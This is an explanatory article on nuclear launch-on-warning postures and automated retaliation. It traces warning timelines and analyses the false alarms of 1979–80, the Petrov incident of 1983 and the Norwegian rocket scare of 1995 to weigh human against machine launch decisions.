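# Automated Nuclear Launch on Warning and Automated Retaliation

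## How a missile warning becomes a launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the equipment and links that a nuclear-armed state uses to learn of an attack and give orders to its nuclear forces. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) cites an estimate that the American version has more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Machines do most of the early work: detecting missiles, calculating where they are heading and passing the result upwards. A person then decides whether to fire back, and in the United States the president alone makes that decision.

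A state could instead let a machine's finding of attack trigger a nuclear strike without a human decision. The danger would depend largely on what happens when the machine is wrong. Sensors and computers sometimes produce false alarms, which are reports of attack when there is none. Under full automation, a false alarm would launch the weapons, whereas if people made the decision, they would have to believe the alarm first.

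People can refuse to launch, but they see the incoming missiles only through the machines, and they have only minutes. How much their presence matters depends on what they can find out in that time beyond what is already on the screen. This section follows the American procedure from the start because it has the fullest public description.

### From the plume to the alert

A land-based intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) fired from Russia takes about thirty minutes to reach the United States. Its engines burn for the first four to seven minutes, and an American infrared satellite detects the hot exhaust about one minute after launch, according to a timeline by the disarmament group Global Zero (2020).

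Software compares the signal with preset thresholds. When a heat signature or a ballistic trajectory exceeds them, the system automatically generates an alert and sends it to command centres such as the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, as Saltini and colleagues describe. Other programs compute each missile's path, its probable point of impact and the time left. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) calls the American early-warning systems semi-automated, with human operators still interpreting the incoming information.

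American practice also requires two different kinds of sensor to agree, which is called dual phenomenology. A satellite detects the heat of the missile's engine, while a ground radar detects the echo from its body, so a false alarm from one gives no particular reason to expect a false alarm from the other at the same time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each kind of sensor has a one in a thousand chance of raising a false alarm in any given hour. If their errors are independent, the chance that both raise a false alarm in the same hour is one in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000).

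The protection from requiring two sensors to agree depends on their errors being independent. A common-cause failure, meaning one fault or belief that defeats several safeguards at once, removes that protection. If bad data enters at the computer that combines the two streams, both sensors will appear to agree, and a false confirmation is as likely as that one fault. Analysts at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, similarly argue that Chinese interest in fusing data from different sensors, together with optimism that artificial intelligence (AI) can tell real alarms from false ones, undermines whatever two-sensor practice China may have.

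The rule also makes a missed attack more likely, because the failure of either sensor blocks confirmation. It delays confirmation too, since a ground radar can't detect a missile until it climbs above the radar's horizon. The first American missile-warning radar network, the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, gave commanders fifteen minutes' notice, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified government documents. If today's radars don't give much more notice than that, the second confirmation would come about halfway through a missile's thirty-minute flight.

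It is hard to tell from outside how strictly the rule is followed. Saltini and colleagues write that the American system triggers an alert only after at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. Hays (2026) writes in *On the Precipice*, a study of American NC3 for the Federation of American Scientists, that a detection by the infrared satellites alone might be enough reason to wake the president. Both could be true if officers start waking people before they regard the attack as confirmed.

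### The conference and the order

The officers on duty then hold a series of scripted calls. According to Hays, an initial threat conference assesses the warning data, a missile attack conference follows once the signs of launch grow stronger, and a final conference oversees the sending of orders. The president joins with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military advisers, who describe the attack and how sure they are that it is happening. The head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, explains the options for retaliation.

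The president may ask these people for advice but need not take it. Once the president has decided, they must transmit the order and carry it out (Congressional Research Service, 2024). General John Hyten, when he headed Strategic Command, said his job was to advise the president, who had the authority to order a launch.

The order goes out as an emergency action message, a short encrypted code sent by ultra-high-frequency radio and satellite. Aircraft transmit it at the same time on very low frequencies, which can reach submarines under water. In the missile silos, two crew members must each confirm the message and act together. Most American weapons also have an electronic lock, the permissive action link, that must receive the right code. Once launched, land-based missiles cannot be recalled, though bombers can still turn back.

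The paired crews, codes and locks are there to check that the order came from the president, but they can't establish whether there is an attack. If a false alarm convinces the president, the resulting order is authentic, and the crews have no sensors of their own to check the warning. So although dozens of people may handle a warning between the satellite and the silo, only those in the warning centres and the conference, before the president decides, can catch a false alarm.

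### Where the minutes go

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American group that works on nuclear risks, starts with a missile flight time of just under thirty minutes and subtracts the time the United States needs to fire. The table shows its figures alongside Hays's figures for the length of the warning.

| | Land-based missiles | Submarine-launched missiles | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of an incoming attack | 15–30 minutes | only minutes | Hays |
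| American launch process | 2 minutes | 12 minutes | Nuclear Threat Initiative |
| Left for warning, assessment and decision out of a 30-minute flight | 28 minutes at most | 18 minutes at most | Nuclear Threat Initiative |

In a timeline by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, confirming that an attack is under way and not a false alarm takes so much of the half hour that the president has two to three minutes at best to weigh the options. Bruce Blair, a former launch control officer who became a disarmament specialist at Princeton, estimated ten minutes at most, according to The Japan Times (2017).

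RAND analysts estimated in 1975, in a report since published by the National Security Archive (2019), that American land-based Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. A missile that has only just left its silo may not survive warheads exploding overhead, so seven minutes is perhaps a safer allowance than two. The last useful moment for a decision is then minute 23. If the radars confirm the attack at around minute 15, eight minutes remain for the conference, the briefing and the decision together. All these numbers are uncertain and some are half a century old, but the result falls between the two estimates.

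An attack from submarines close to the coast leaves much less time to decide. The seven minutes alone could take up the entire warning time. Yet the threat of such an attack partly drew American officers towards firing early. An official history written in 1968 by Strategic Air Command, then in charge of the bombers and land-based missiles, suggested that "a fire on warning doctrine was the best military answer" to submarine missiles aimed at the silos. The danger to the decision-maker adds to the pressure. A study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the US government, ranks an attack aimed at the national leadership as the most worrisome threat in terms of decision time.

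For American submarines, however, the twelve-minute launch process matters little while they remain hidden at sea, because an attack on the silos would not damage them. The time pressure applies to the weapons and leaders that the incoming missiles could destroy.

### Launch on warning, launch under attack, riding it out

Launch on warning means firing nuclear weapons because sensors report incoming missiles, before any has exploded. As early as mid-1959, the scientist Jerome Wiesner, later White House science adviser, noted that sensors able to detect a Soviet launch would give the United States time to ready and fire its own missiles before the attack destroyed them. Retaliation after impact, which planners also call riding out the attack, means absorbing the strike and then firing back with whatever weapons survive.

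"Launch under attack" has two meanings. Hays uses it for firing after the first detonations on American or allied territory. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, notes that American officials usually mean something else. The Departments of Defense and State use the term for launching land-based missiles on warning from several independent sensors, before any warhead has landed. Su and colleagues reasonably call that label misleading, since the useful distinction when thinking about false alarms is whether anything has exploded yet. By that test, the officials are describing launch on warning, so Hays's usage is worth keeping.

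If a warning of missiles in flight is false, that becomes clear within half an hour, when nothing lands. A state that rides out the attack can wait to find out, whereas a state that launches on warning has to act before then.

### Who could launch on warning now

The United States can launch on warning or under attack. Both options entered its central war plan during the Carter and Reagan administrations, though a president might not choose either today. Hays finds it unclear which of the three responses American plans mainly rely on. He thinks the vagueness is deliberate, because an adversary who cannot predict the response has less to gain from a surprise strike.

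There is less public evidence about Russia. Su and colleagues report that outside analysts apply both labels to Russian forces. They also report that Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, includes receiving data on ballistic missile launches among the conditions that bear on nuclear use. This is at least consistent with a readiness to fire before impact.

China appears to be building the capability. In the Pentagon's yearly assessment, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), American officials judge that China "probably made progress" during 2024 towards an "early warning counterstrike". They describe this as "similar to launch on warning" (quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military*) and expect China to keep refining and practising it for the rest of the decade. Chinese satellites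 can reportedly detect an ICBM within about 90 seconds of launch, an alert can reach a command centre in three to four minutes, and large ground radars can probably corroborate it (same assessment, cited in Erickson 2025). The officials also judge that China has likely loaded more than 100 silos with missiles, very likely to support this posture, according to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

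These estimates come from an adversary and are often qualified with "probably" or "likely". Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, notes that the new, shorter format concentrates on new information and no longer repeats older findings, so an omission need not mean that the Pentagon has changed its assessment. Some Chinese testimony supports the estimates. Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel of the Chinese rocket force quoted by Su and colleagues, has claimed that China can retaliate before an enemy's nuclear weapons land. The Jamestown analysts think it unlikely that China would keep an automated retaliation system as part of the posture.

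India, like China, has a policy of never using nuclear weapons first, but some analysts think it is moving towards launch on warning, partly because it now stores some missiles in sealed canisters that allow crews to fit the warheads in advance. India and Pakistan are so close together that they have far less time to assess a warning. After India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistani air bases in May 2025, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said his country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead.

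### Where the last human decision falls

Any of these postures can include people in the launch process or bypass them. The possible arrangements differ in whether the last human decision comes before or after the machine reports an attack.

In a human chain, such as the American one, the finding must pass through one or more people who can stop it. American automation processes information, suggests options and transmits orders at machine speed, but Saltini and colleagues say explicitly that it makes no launch decisions.

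With a direct trigger, the finding starts the strike with no further human decision. Saltini and colleagues list a "fully automated launch system" among the means of positive control, the measures that ensure weapons fire when the legitimate authority wants them to. Negative control ensures that they never fire otherwise. A direct trigger makes retaliation as certain as possible but removes the human check against a mistaken strike.

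Automation that people must first arm lies in between. Leaders switch it on, probably in a crisis, and it can then lead to a launch if its conditions are met. Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliation after a strike that destroyed the leadership, is the usual example. Requiring people to arm the system limits the danger to the days or hours when it is on, but this helps less than it seems to if false alarms cluster in crises, as they may well do. In Hays's scenario of a confrontation in Europe, cyber intrusions and ambiguous heat signatures affect the warning network before anyone has launched anything. Once armed, a system may fire by itself, or it may only release the weapons to a crew who then decide, which keeps a short human chain between the machine's finding and a launch.

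Automated retaliation is a nuclear strike that a machine orders, or enables others to order, once preset signs of an attack are detected. Under predelegation, a leader instead authorizes subordinates in advance to launch in set circumstances, such as when they lose contact with the capital. The leader still decides before those circumstances arise, as when arming an automated system, but a person judges whether they have occurred.

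Officials and engineers often describe human involvement in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve the act before it happens. With a human on the loop, the act goes ahead unless a person interrupts it. Hesitation or a broken telephone line would therefore prevent the act in the first case and allow it in the second. Governments use both phrases freely, but Su and colleagues found little clarity about what individual states mean by them.

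Even with an officer formally in the loop, human approval adds almost nothing to the system's safety if the officer always confirms what the screen shows. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgment. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, expects it to be strongest under time pressure, ambiguity and extreme stress, which are the conditions of the roughly eight minutes worked out above.

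### Predicted impact and sensed detonations

An automated system also needs a definition of attack, which could be based on either of two kinds of evidence. The system could act on predicted impacts, which computers calculate from satellite and radar tracks of the missiles, or it could act only after sensors detect nuclear explosions. The United States already has sensors that detect nuclear explosions. They belong to the Nuclear Detonation Detection System and are mainly on Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites.

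Automation that acts on predicted impact is vulnerable to every error that can affect early warning. A sensor may misread a natural source of heat, a computer may circulate faulty data, or the rocket may be real but harmless. The system cannot wait to see whether anything lands, because it is designed to fire before then. A false missile warning cannot trigger automation that acts on detonations unless another fault also produces a false sign of an explosion. A nuclear explosion leaves several kinds of trace (a flash, radiation, a shock through the ground), and a designer can require the system to detect them together before it acts. On the face of it, such a system should have far fewer false alarms, but it does nothing to save missiles in their silos.

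A system that retaliates when it detects nuclear explosions would typically err by misinterpreting a real one. The explosion might come from an accident with a state's own weapon, from terrorists, or from a single enemy missile fired without authority, and a machine that counts explosions has no obvious way to tell these from the start of a war. Designers may also use loss of communication as a sign of attack. Saltini and colleagues describe "fail-deadly" components that work this way, but links can fail for many reasons besides war, and a nuclear accident would itself create some of them. Hays reports that modernisation of the detonation sensors has lagged behind the rest of the American space-based warning system and could leave them its weakest part.

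## The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, and on 3 and 6 June 1980, screens in American command posts falsely showed a large Soviet missile attack. Each time, the error arose in the computer system of the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian headquarters in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. NORAD collected data from the warning sensors and sent its results to Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon's National Military Command Center and a reserve post in Maryland.

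A much earlier alarm, on 5 October 1960, started with a sensor. The radar at Thule in Greenland reported dozens of incoming missiles and NORAD went to its highest alert, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. The radar had picked up echoes from the moon. A launch trigger connected directly to the radar could not have checked the report against satellite data, because the infrared satellites were still about a decade away.

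### The warning conferences and how often they met

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes three levels of scripted calls between command posts in 1980. In a missile display conference, duty officers examined the data until NORAD's commander judged whether there was a threat. If he thought there might be one, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started measures to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have added the president, but nobody had ever convened one.

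| Conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

The routine conferences, almost seven a day over the eighteen months, dealt with natural sources of heat and with adjustments to the sensors. Few people would call these false alarms of an attack. The conferences in the second row are closer to what people usually mean by a false alarm, and there were about 37 of them for every threat assessment conference. Any estimate of how often a direct trigger would misfire depends heavily on which row's count it uses.

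Some sources also cite a total of 1,152 "moderately serious" false alarms for 1977 to 1984. This total probably refers to the conferences in the second row, because it averages 2.8 a week, close to their rate of 2.7 a week in the first half of 1980. Hart and Goldwater's counts end in June 1980, so they cannot confirm it. If the total does refer to those conferences, duty officers resolved nearly all of the 1,152 alarms without calling anyone senior.

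There is less evidence about threat assessment conferences in the other years. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, reported a seven-minute conference on 21 June 1978, which NORAD ended after finding a computer error in a radar system. Odom (1978) wrote in *Daily Report Item* that it was the third that year. NORAD spokesmen told the senators that computers or communications equipment sent false information perhaps two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records.

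### 9 November 1979

NORAD was testing software on the computers that also handled live warnings, and a simulated Soviet attack reached the live warning displays. NORAD could not afterwards reproduce how this happened, and months later its commander still did not know whether to blame a person, a computer or both. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats a common version of the story, in which a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), that version is a distortion.

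The screens showed about 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive. The same picture appeared at Strategic Air Command and in the Pentagon, and officers convened a threat assessment conference. Ten fighters took off, as did the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, without the president aboard. Accounts differ on the alert level of the missile forces. The Union of Concerned Scientists says launch crews were put on the highest alert, while the New York Times, as quoted by Gulf News, reported a "low level alert" at the bases.

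According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, the test data ran for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes from when the data first appeared to assess that no attack was under way. The alarm ended because the satellites had detected no launches and the radar sites, when asked, reported tracking no missiles. NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that almost from the start they had thought the warning was very probably false. Hart wanted to know why nobody had informed the president or the secretary of defense at the time.

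### The failed circuit of June 1980

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, and the count soon reached 200. Officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. Within two minutes of the first false display, Strategic Air Command had nevertheless ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Secretary of Defense Harold Brown to President Carter.

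The display cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board. Six minutes into the alarm, the screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Six minutes later, the Pentagon's display began to show 200 missiles, and the duty officer there opened a missile display conference. The Pentagon's display then showed 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.

He raised the call to a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater explain that he did this to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but a conference at that level automatically triggered protective measures. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD confirmed there was no attack and stayed up for several hours. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, and the bomber alert ended one minute later.

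NORAD tested its lines to the other posts by constantly sending a filler message in the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. A 46-cent integrated circuit in the device that assembled the messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own display never showed an attack because it received its data by another route, and NORAD could not see what it was sending to the other posts.

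Officers at the command posts had three reasons to disbelieve the screens. The sensors had detected nothing, the displayed numbers did not change as they would in an attack, and the displays differed from post to post. Brown (1980) told Carter in *False Missile Alerts* that the right people had recognised the error within two to three minutes.

The same component had shown 2,020 missiles on Strategic Air Command's screen for six seconds on 28 May, but nobody moved any forces. After the 3 June alarm, engineers installed a program to catch the error, then ran the system in the same configuration as that night to find the cause. At 3:38 p.m. on 6 June the fault returned, and the program did not stop it. Strategic Air Command saw 2,000 land-based missiles on its display and again had its bomber crews start their engines. NORAD said at once that it had no confidence in the displays, and the alert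 ended after 17 minutes.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, lists a further threat assessment conference on 6 June in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). Brown's memorandum mentions only a missile display conference, and the White House note *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, also places the incident below the level of a threat assessment conference. The two papers written at the time are probably right.

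One famous episode is harder to date. Robert Gates, later secretary of defense, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when a third call told him that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to 9 November 1979, and the Arms Control Association dates it to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely because the hour fits and stray twos could have produced the number 2,200. The story is second-hand and was told years later, but if it is roughly accurate, Brzezinski was about to advise the president and still believed the attack was real after the duty officers had begun to doubt it.

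### What a direct trigger would have done

In two other alarms from these months, a sensor had detected a real object. One came on 3 October 1979, when one of three West Coast radars reported, with "high confidence", a submarine-launched missile that would come down 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The radar was tracking an old rocket body falling out of orbit. The Pentagon duty officer considered a call that would have brought in Brzezinski and Brown, but decided against it because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom (1979) gave Brzezinski this account the same day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*. He found it "very chilling" to wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

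In March 1980, a Soviet submarine exercise near the Kuril Islands produced an unusual missile track. The "fan" of places where one missile might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reported that the threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, once officers had established that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, on the Soviet side of the Pacific. By then the president's command aircraft had started moving.

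The table shows what would probably have happened if a machine had been allowed to launch on the same data. The last column also assumes that the machine read a satellite and a radar directly and could launch only if both showed an attack.

| Alarm | Acting on the reported attack alone | Also requiring satellite and radar to agree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | Fires if one missile is enough | Holds |
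| 9 November 1979 | Fires | Holds |
| 15 March 1980 | Fires if a possible course is enough | May still fire |
| 28 May 1980 | Fires unless it waits more than six seconds | Holds |
| 3 and 6 June 1980 | Fires | Holds |

A machine that required confirmation from a second sensor could have stopped most of these alarms without human intervention, but much depends on where it got its data. In November the simulated attack was inside NORAD's computer. A scenario written to test warning software would presumably contain both satellite and radar reports, which would make it a common-cause failure for any check carried out in that computer. The June messages had separate spaces for submarine-launched and land-based missiles, and the broken chip put twos in both. A machine that treated those entries as independent reports would have mistaken the chip's errors for confirmation.

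The satellites and Pave Paws, the main radar system for submarine-launched missiles, sent data directly to all four command posts, including those of Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. A program at either of those two could have compared NORAD's message with the direct data and rejected the message. For land-based missiles, it could have used only the satellite data, because the radars that tracked those missiles reported only to NORAD.

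The March alarm would have been harder for such a rule to reject, since the missiles existed and both kinds of sensor could have detected them. The machine would have needed a more exact prediction of impact, or a minimum number of missiles before it could act. But an attack on the national leadership might use too few missiles to reach that minimum, and such an attack is one reason a state might want automated retaliation.

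Hart and Goldwater concluded that "the total system worked properly" in June because people had corrected the machines. That is fair, but a program can check two of the three clues those people used in seconds, namely the sensors' lack of detections and the disagreement between command posts. The officers' advantage over a program was that they could catch a fault that nobody had foreseen. The engineers who wrote the patch after 3 June knew what they were looking for, and their patch still failed on 6 June.

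The officers were also judging in fairly easy conditions. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the political scientist Scott Sagan holds that a crisis with Moscow, or a Soviet missile test at the same moment, could have made them more inclined to believe the screens. Brown put Soviet test launches at about 50 to 60 a year, so the chance that one would coincide with a given half-hour alarm was below one in a hundred. A coinciding test would also have made the false alarm harder for a machine to reject, because the sensors would have detected a real launch.

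People who readily doubt the screens may also doubt a real warning. The senators wondered whether the controllers could have coped with a real attack that followed a burst of stray data, and Brown told Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms lead people to ignore a real one.

### The repairs and their limits

After the November 1979 alarm, NORAD moved software testing to a separate site, which cost $16 million. It had asked for a separate test computer before the alarm, but the request failed for lack of funds. After the June 1980 alarms, it changed the filler message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning, and added programs that checked each outgoing message against the data used to produce it. These repairs would also have made it safer to let warnings trigger a launch directly.

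Other changes added human checks. NORAD's staff got a display of what they were sending, and its commander now had to release every outgoing warning. The command posts kept voice lines open at all times to identify false displays quickly. Strategic Air Command's duty officer had been required to alert the bomber force on any indication of attack. Now, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds.

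Nobody claimed that this would end false alarms. Investigators blamed one chip, but Brown told Carter in July 1980 that NORAD could not make it fail again in tests, and that an unrelated malfunction might someday cause another alert. GAO considered the November and June failures preventable but thought radars could still report launches that had not happened, since no design covers every exception.

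Five years later Bowsher (1985), the comptroller general and head of GAO, told Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that false events "have not stopped". He added that NORAD's computers and those at the other command posts still did not process data identically, so the same input could lead to different assessments. The Air Force had known of the problem since 1980 and had resolved about half of the differences. Disagreement between the posts had helped to expose a false attack in June 1980, but the differences in processing might also have made them disagree about a real one.

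## The Soviet false alarm of 1983 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning computer reported five American missile launches that had not happened. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the satellite control centre, told his superiors that the alarm was false, and many people credit him with preventing a nuclear war. He had less evidence to judge by than the American officers who faced false alarms in 1979 and 1980. Their satellites had detected no launches, which helped to expose the computer faults, but Petrov's false alarm came from the satellites themselves.

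### How sunlight looked like missiles

The satellite system, called Oko ("eye"), went on full duty in 1982. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Soviet and Russian nuclear forces, describes its design in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002). Each satellite followed an elongated orbit that took it almost 40,000 kilometres from the Earth. Near the top of the orbit, it viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, so a rising missile soon appeared against dark space, where an infrared sensor could detect its exhaust. These satellites could not detect exhaust against the Earth's surface.

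Each satellite could watch the missile fields for about six hours a day, so continuous cover needed at least four. Podvig's dates for launches and failures indicate that seven were working in September 1983. The designers wanted several satellites to watch the same fields at once, because direct sunlight or sunlight reflected from clouds could blind one of them. They therefore knew that sunlight was a hazard, though perhaps not in the form it took that night.

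In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) offer what they call a guess about the cause. The grazing view was supposed to suppress reflected sunlight because a long stretch of atmosphere absorbed much of it. High clouds over Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana would have been above most of that air. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in all directions, but near the autumn equinox the sun, the missile field and the satellite Cosmos 1382 could line up so that the clouds acted as mirrors. As one cloud after another reflected the light, the computer counted one launch, then two, and eventually five.

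The next year the Soviet Union stationed a satellite over the eastern Atlantic to watch the same fields from another direction, which fits this explanation. In his history, Podvig attributes the false alarm to software that could not handle reflected sunlight. Both accounts can be true, because the light had to reach the sensor and the software then had to classify it as a missile. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, this may have been the first such alignment since the system entered service. If so, the engineers had no earlier example to learn from.

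### What Petrov saw and what he reported

Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a closed military site about 70 kilometres southwest of Moscow. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) describes a siren and a wall panel that lit up with the word "LAUNCH" in red. The computer rated the detection as highly reliable. As it reported further launches, the warning changed to "MISSILE ATTACK".

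Petrov's instructions were to verify the warning and report his assessment to the headquarters of the early-warning system. Officers there reported to the General Staff, which would consult the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, about retaliation. This account of the procedure comes from the journalist David Hoffman. Chatham House, a London research institute, considers it the most reliable.

The more detailed accounts agree that Petrov telephoned his superiors and told them the alarm was false. Some writers say instead that he kept the warning to himself. The Arms Control Association says he refused to pass it to Moscow, and *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) says he "did not report", although its next sentence says he called army headquarters about a malfunction.

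Even if Petrov had stayed silent, his superiors might have learned of the alarm. Podvig told Korducki that any launch alert automatically went up to the higher command centres. Forden and colleagues had earlier thought this possible, because Petrov's recollections suggested that the General Staff was calling him for more information. If the alert did go up automatically, Petrov could not have blocked it, and his superiors would have received both the computer's alarm and his separate opinion that it was wrong.

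He based that opinion partly on the small number of missiles, which all appeared to come from a single base. Petrov had learned to expect an American attack with hundreds of missiles, and he later told Hoffman that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles" (quoted in Shipler, 2022). According to Chatham House, he also doubted the warning because the system gave it the highest reliability rating, which should not have been possible in those conditions.

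Petrov also cited the lack of radar confirmation, but this was weak evidence at the time. Forden and colleagues estimated that Soviet radars gave up to 15 minutes of warning and satellites perhaps 30. According to Shipler, Petrov had about five minutes to make sense of the alarm. Missiles launched from Montana would not yet have come into the radars' view, so the lack of detections became strong evidence only about ten minutes later.

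Chatham House reports that Petrov checked the readings from the other satellites and found that they matched the first warning. Forden and colleagues mention only Cosmos 1382, the satellite whose turn it was to watch the United States. If the readings did match, the satellites shared the error, and requiring two of them to agree would not have stopped the alarm.

Petrov put the odds of a real attack at 50–50, so in reporting a false alarm he was also choosing which mistake he would rather make. Another officer might have chosen differently. Petrov was covering for a sick colleague, and he was a trained engineer who had spent several weeks debugging the main computer. He had good reason to distrust the system, since only seven of the first thirteen satellites had lasted more than 100 days.

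### Whether his superiors would have launched

Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, argues in the journal *Survival* (2026) that Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch if he had passed on the warning. He cites the extreme tension between Moscow and Washington, in a passage quoted by the Russian-language outlet RTVI. Nazir and Imtiaz give the same reason for calling a retaliatory strike "almost certain".

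The tension was real. Soviet intelligence was collecting signs of an American first strike under an operation begun in 1981, and the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe. On 1 September, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner that they took for an American reconnaissance aircraft, killing all 269 people on board. This is perhaps the best evidence for Orlando's view, because it shows Soviet officers using lethal force after misidentifying a target. But they did not need the national leadership's approval to shoot down an aircraft, as they would have for a nuclear launch.

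Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) makes a similar-sounding claim, that the Soviet Union would almost certainly have retaliated if the United States had attacked. Few would dispute this, but Petrov prevented a war only if Soviet leaders would have launched on the warning alone.

Podvig thinks the Soviet leadership would have waited. He argues in *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* (2003) that the Soviet Union never treated launch on warning as its main option and never built a warning system good enough for it. The radar network had gaps, and the satellites could not see missiles launched from submarines. The system was meant to detect a massive attack. Planners accepted that it might miss a small one because they expected enough weapons to survive to retaliate. On that reasoning, a warning of five missiles gave the leadership little reason to hurry.

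Podvig told Korducki that "nobody would've launched anything based on" the alert. If the leaders had taken it seriously, he said, they would first have issued a preliminary command, which only enabled the system to transmit a launch order. They would have decided to fire only after direct evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

Some of Podvig's own writing is less reassuring. In a 2000 article, he, Forden and Postol called the incident "all but disastrous" and found it unclear who had authority to launch at the time. In 2003 he noted that neither Moscow nor Washington had officially ruled out launch on warning and that both could fire within minutes. He also explained that Soviet planners expected a "period of tensions", lasting hours or days, before any nuclear war, which would give them time to put their forces on alert. He takes this as a reason why early warning mattered less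 to them. But in the autumn of 1983, when Soviet leaders already feared an attack, this expectation could have made the alarm more believable.

His account also describes what the procedure required, and frightened leaders can depart from procedure. It is still much better supported than Orlando's claim, which, at least as RTVI quotes it, infers a launch from the political mood. To launch, Soviet leaders would have had to abandon their usual plan over five missiles that only one type of sensor had reported, and either act before the radars could check the report or ignore the radars. That seems unlikely, though nobody can rule it out.

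Chatham House suggests that Petrov's report averted a possible preliminary command, which would have made the command chain ready to carry a launch order. That command would not have launched any missiles, so Petrov may well have prevented something less than a war. But it would have removed one barrier to a launch if another error had followed. According to the institute, it is generally understood that senior officials did not discuss the details of the suspected attack at the time, though accounts differ. Investigators later questioned Petrov's conduct, and he believed they wanted a scapegoat for a system that the Soviet Union had rushed into service.

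### The rocket from Andøya

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage Black Brant XII research rocket from Andøya in northern Norway. It carried instruments to study the northern lights and climbed to 1,453 kilometres, according to EUCOM, the American military command for Europe. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022) reports that the Olenegorsk radar station in northwestern Russia detected the rocket. A Russian military newspaper says the radar at Pechora detected it, and both radars may have tracked it.

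The scientists had notified more than 30 countries, including Russia, but the notice did not reach the radar operators. According to one Russian account, the notice gave the launch site but no exact time, because the launch depended on the weather. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) collects these and other Western and Russian accounts of the incident.

The rocket's path looked to the operators like that of a Trident missile fired from an American submarine. Russian officers had considered that the United States might begin an attack by exploding a single warhead at high altitude to blind their radars to the missiles that followed. Seeing only one missile was therefore less reassuring than the small number had been to Petrov.

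In 1997, Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian diplomat, described how the warning system responded. Computers classified the rocket as a combat missile and automatically activated the system up to President Boris Yeltsin's "nuclear briefcase", the portable terminal that connects the president to his commanders. Within minutes, officers assessed the rocket's track and lowered the alert. The alert reportedly never reached the launch crews. Officers at the warning station told the newspaper *Izvestia* that the rocket was heading towards Spitsbergen, a Norwegian island in the Arctic, and required no extraordinary action.

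Satellites probably helped too. The Cato Institute counts four false nuclear alerts over two decades and finds that in three of them, including one in Russia, satellite data reassured leaders while other systems indicated an attack. The Russian case must be the 1995 rocket, since the fourth alert was the 1983 alarm that Petrov handled. Oko could not have seen a missile rising from the Norwegian Sea, but it could show that no missiles had left their silos in the United States.

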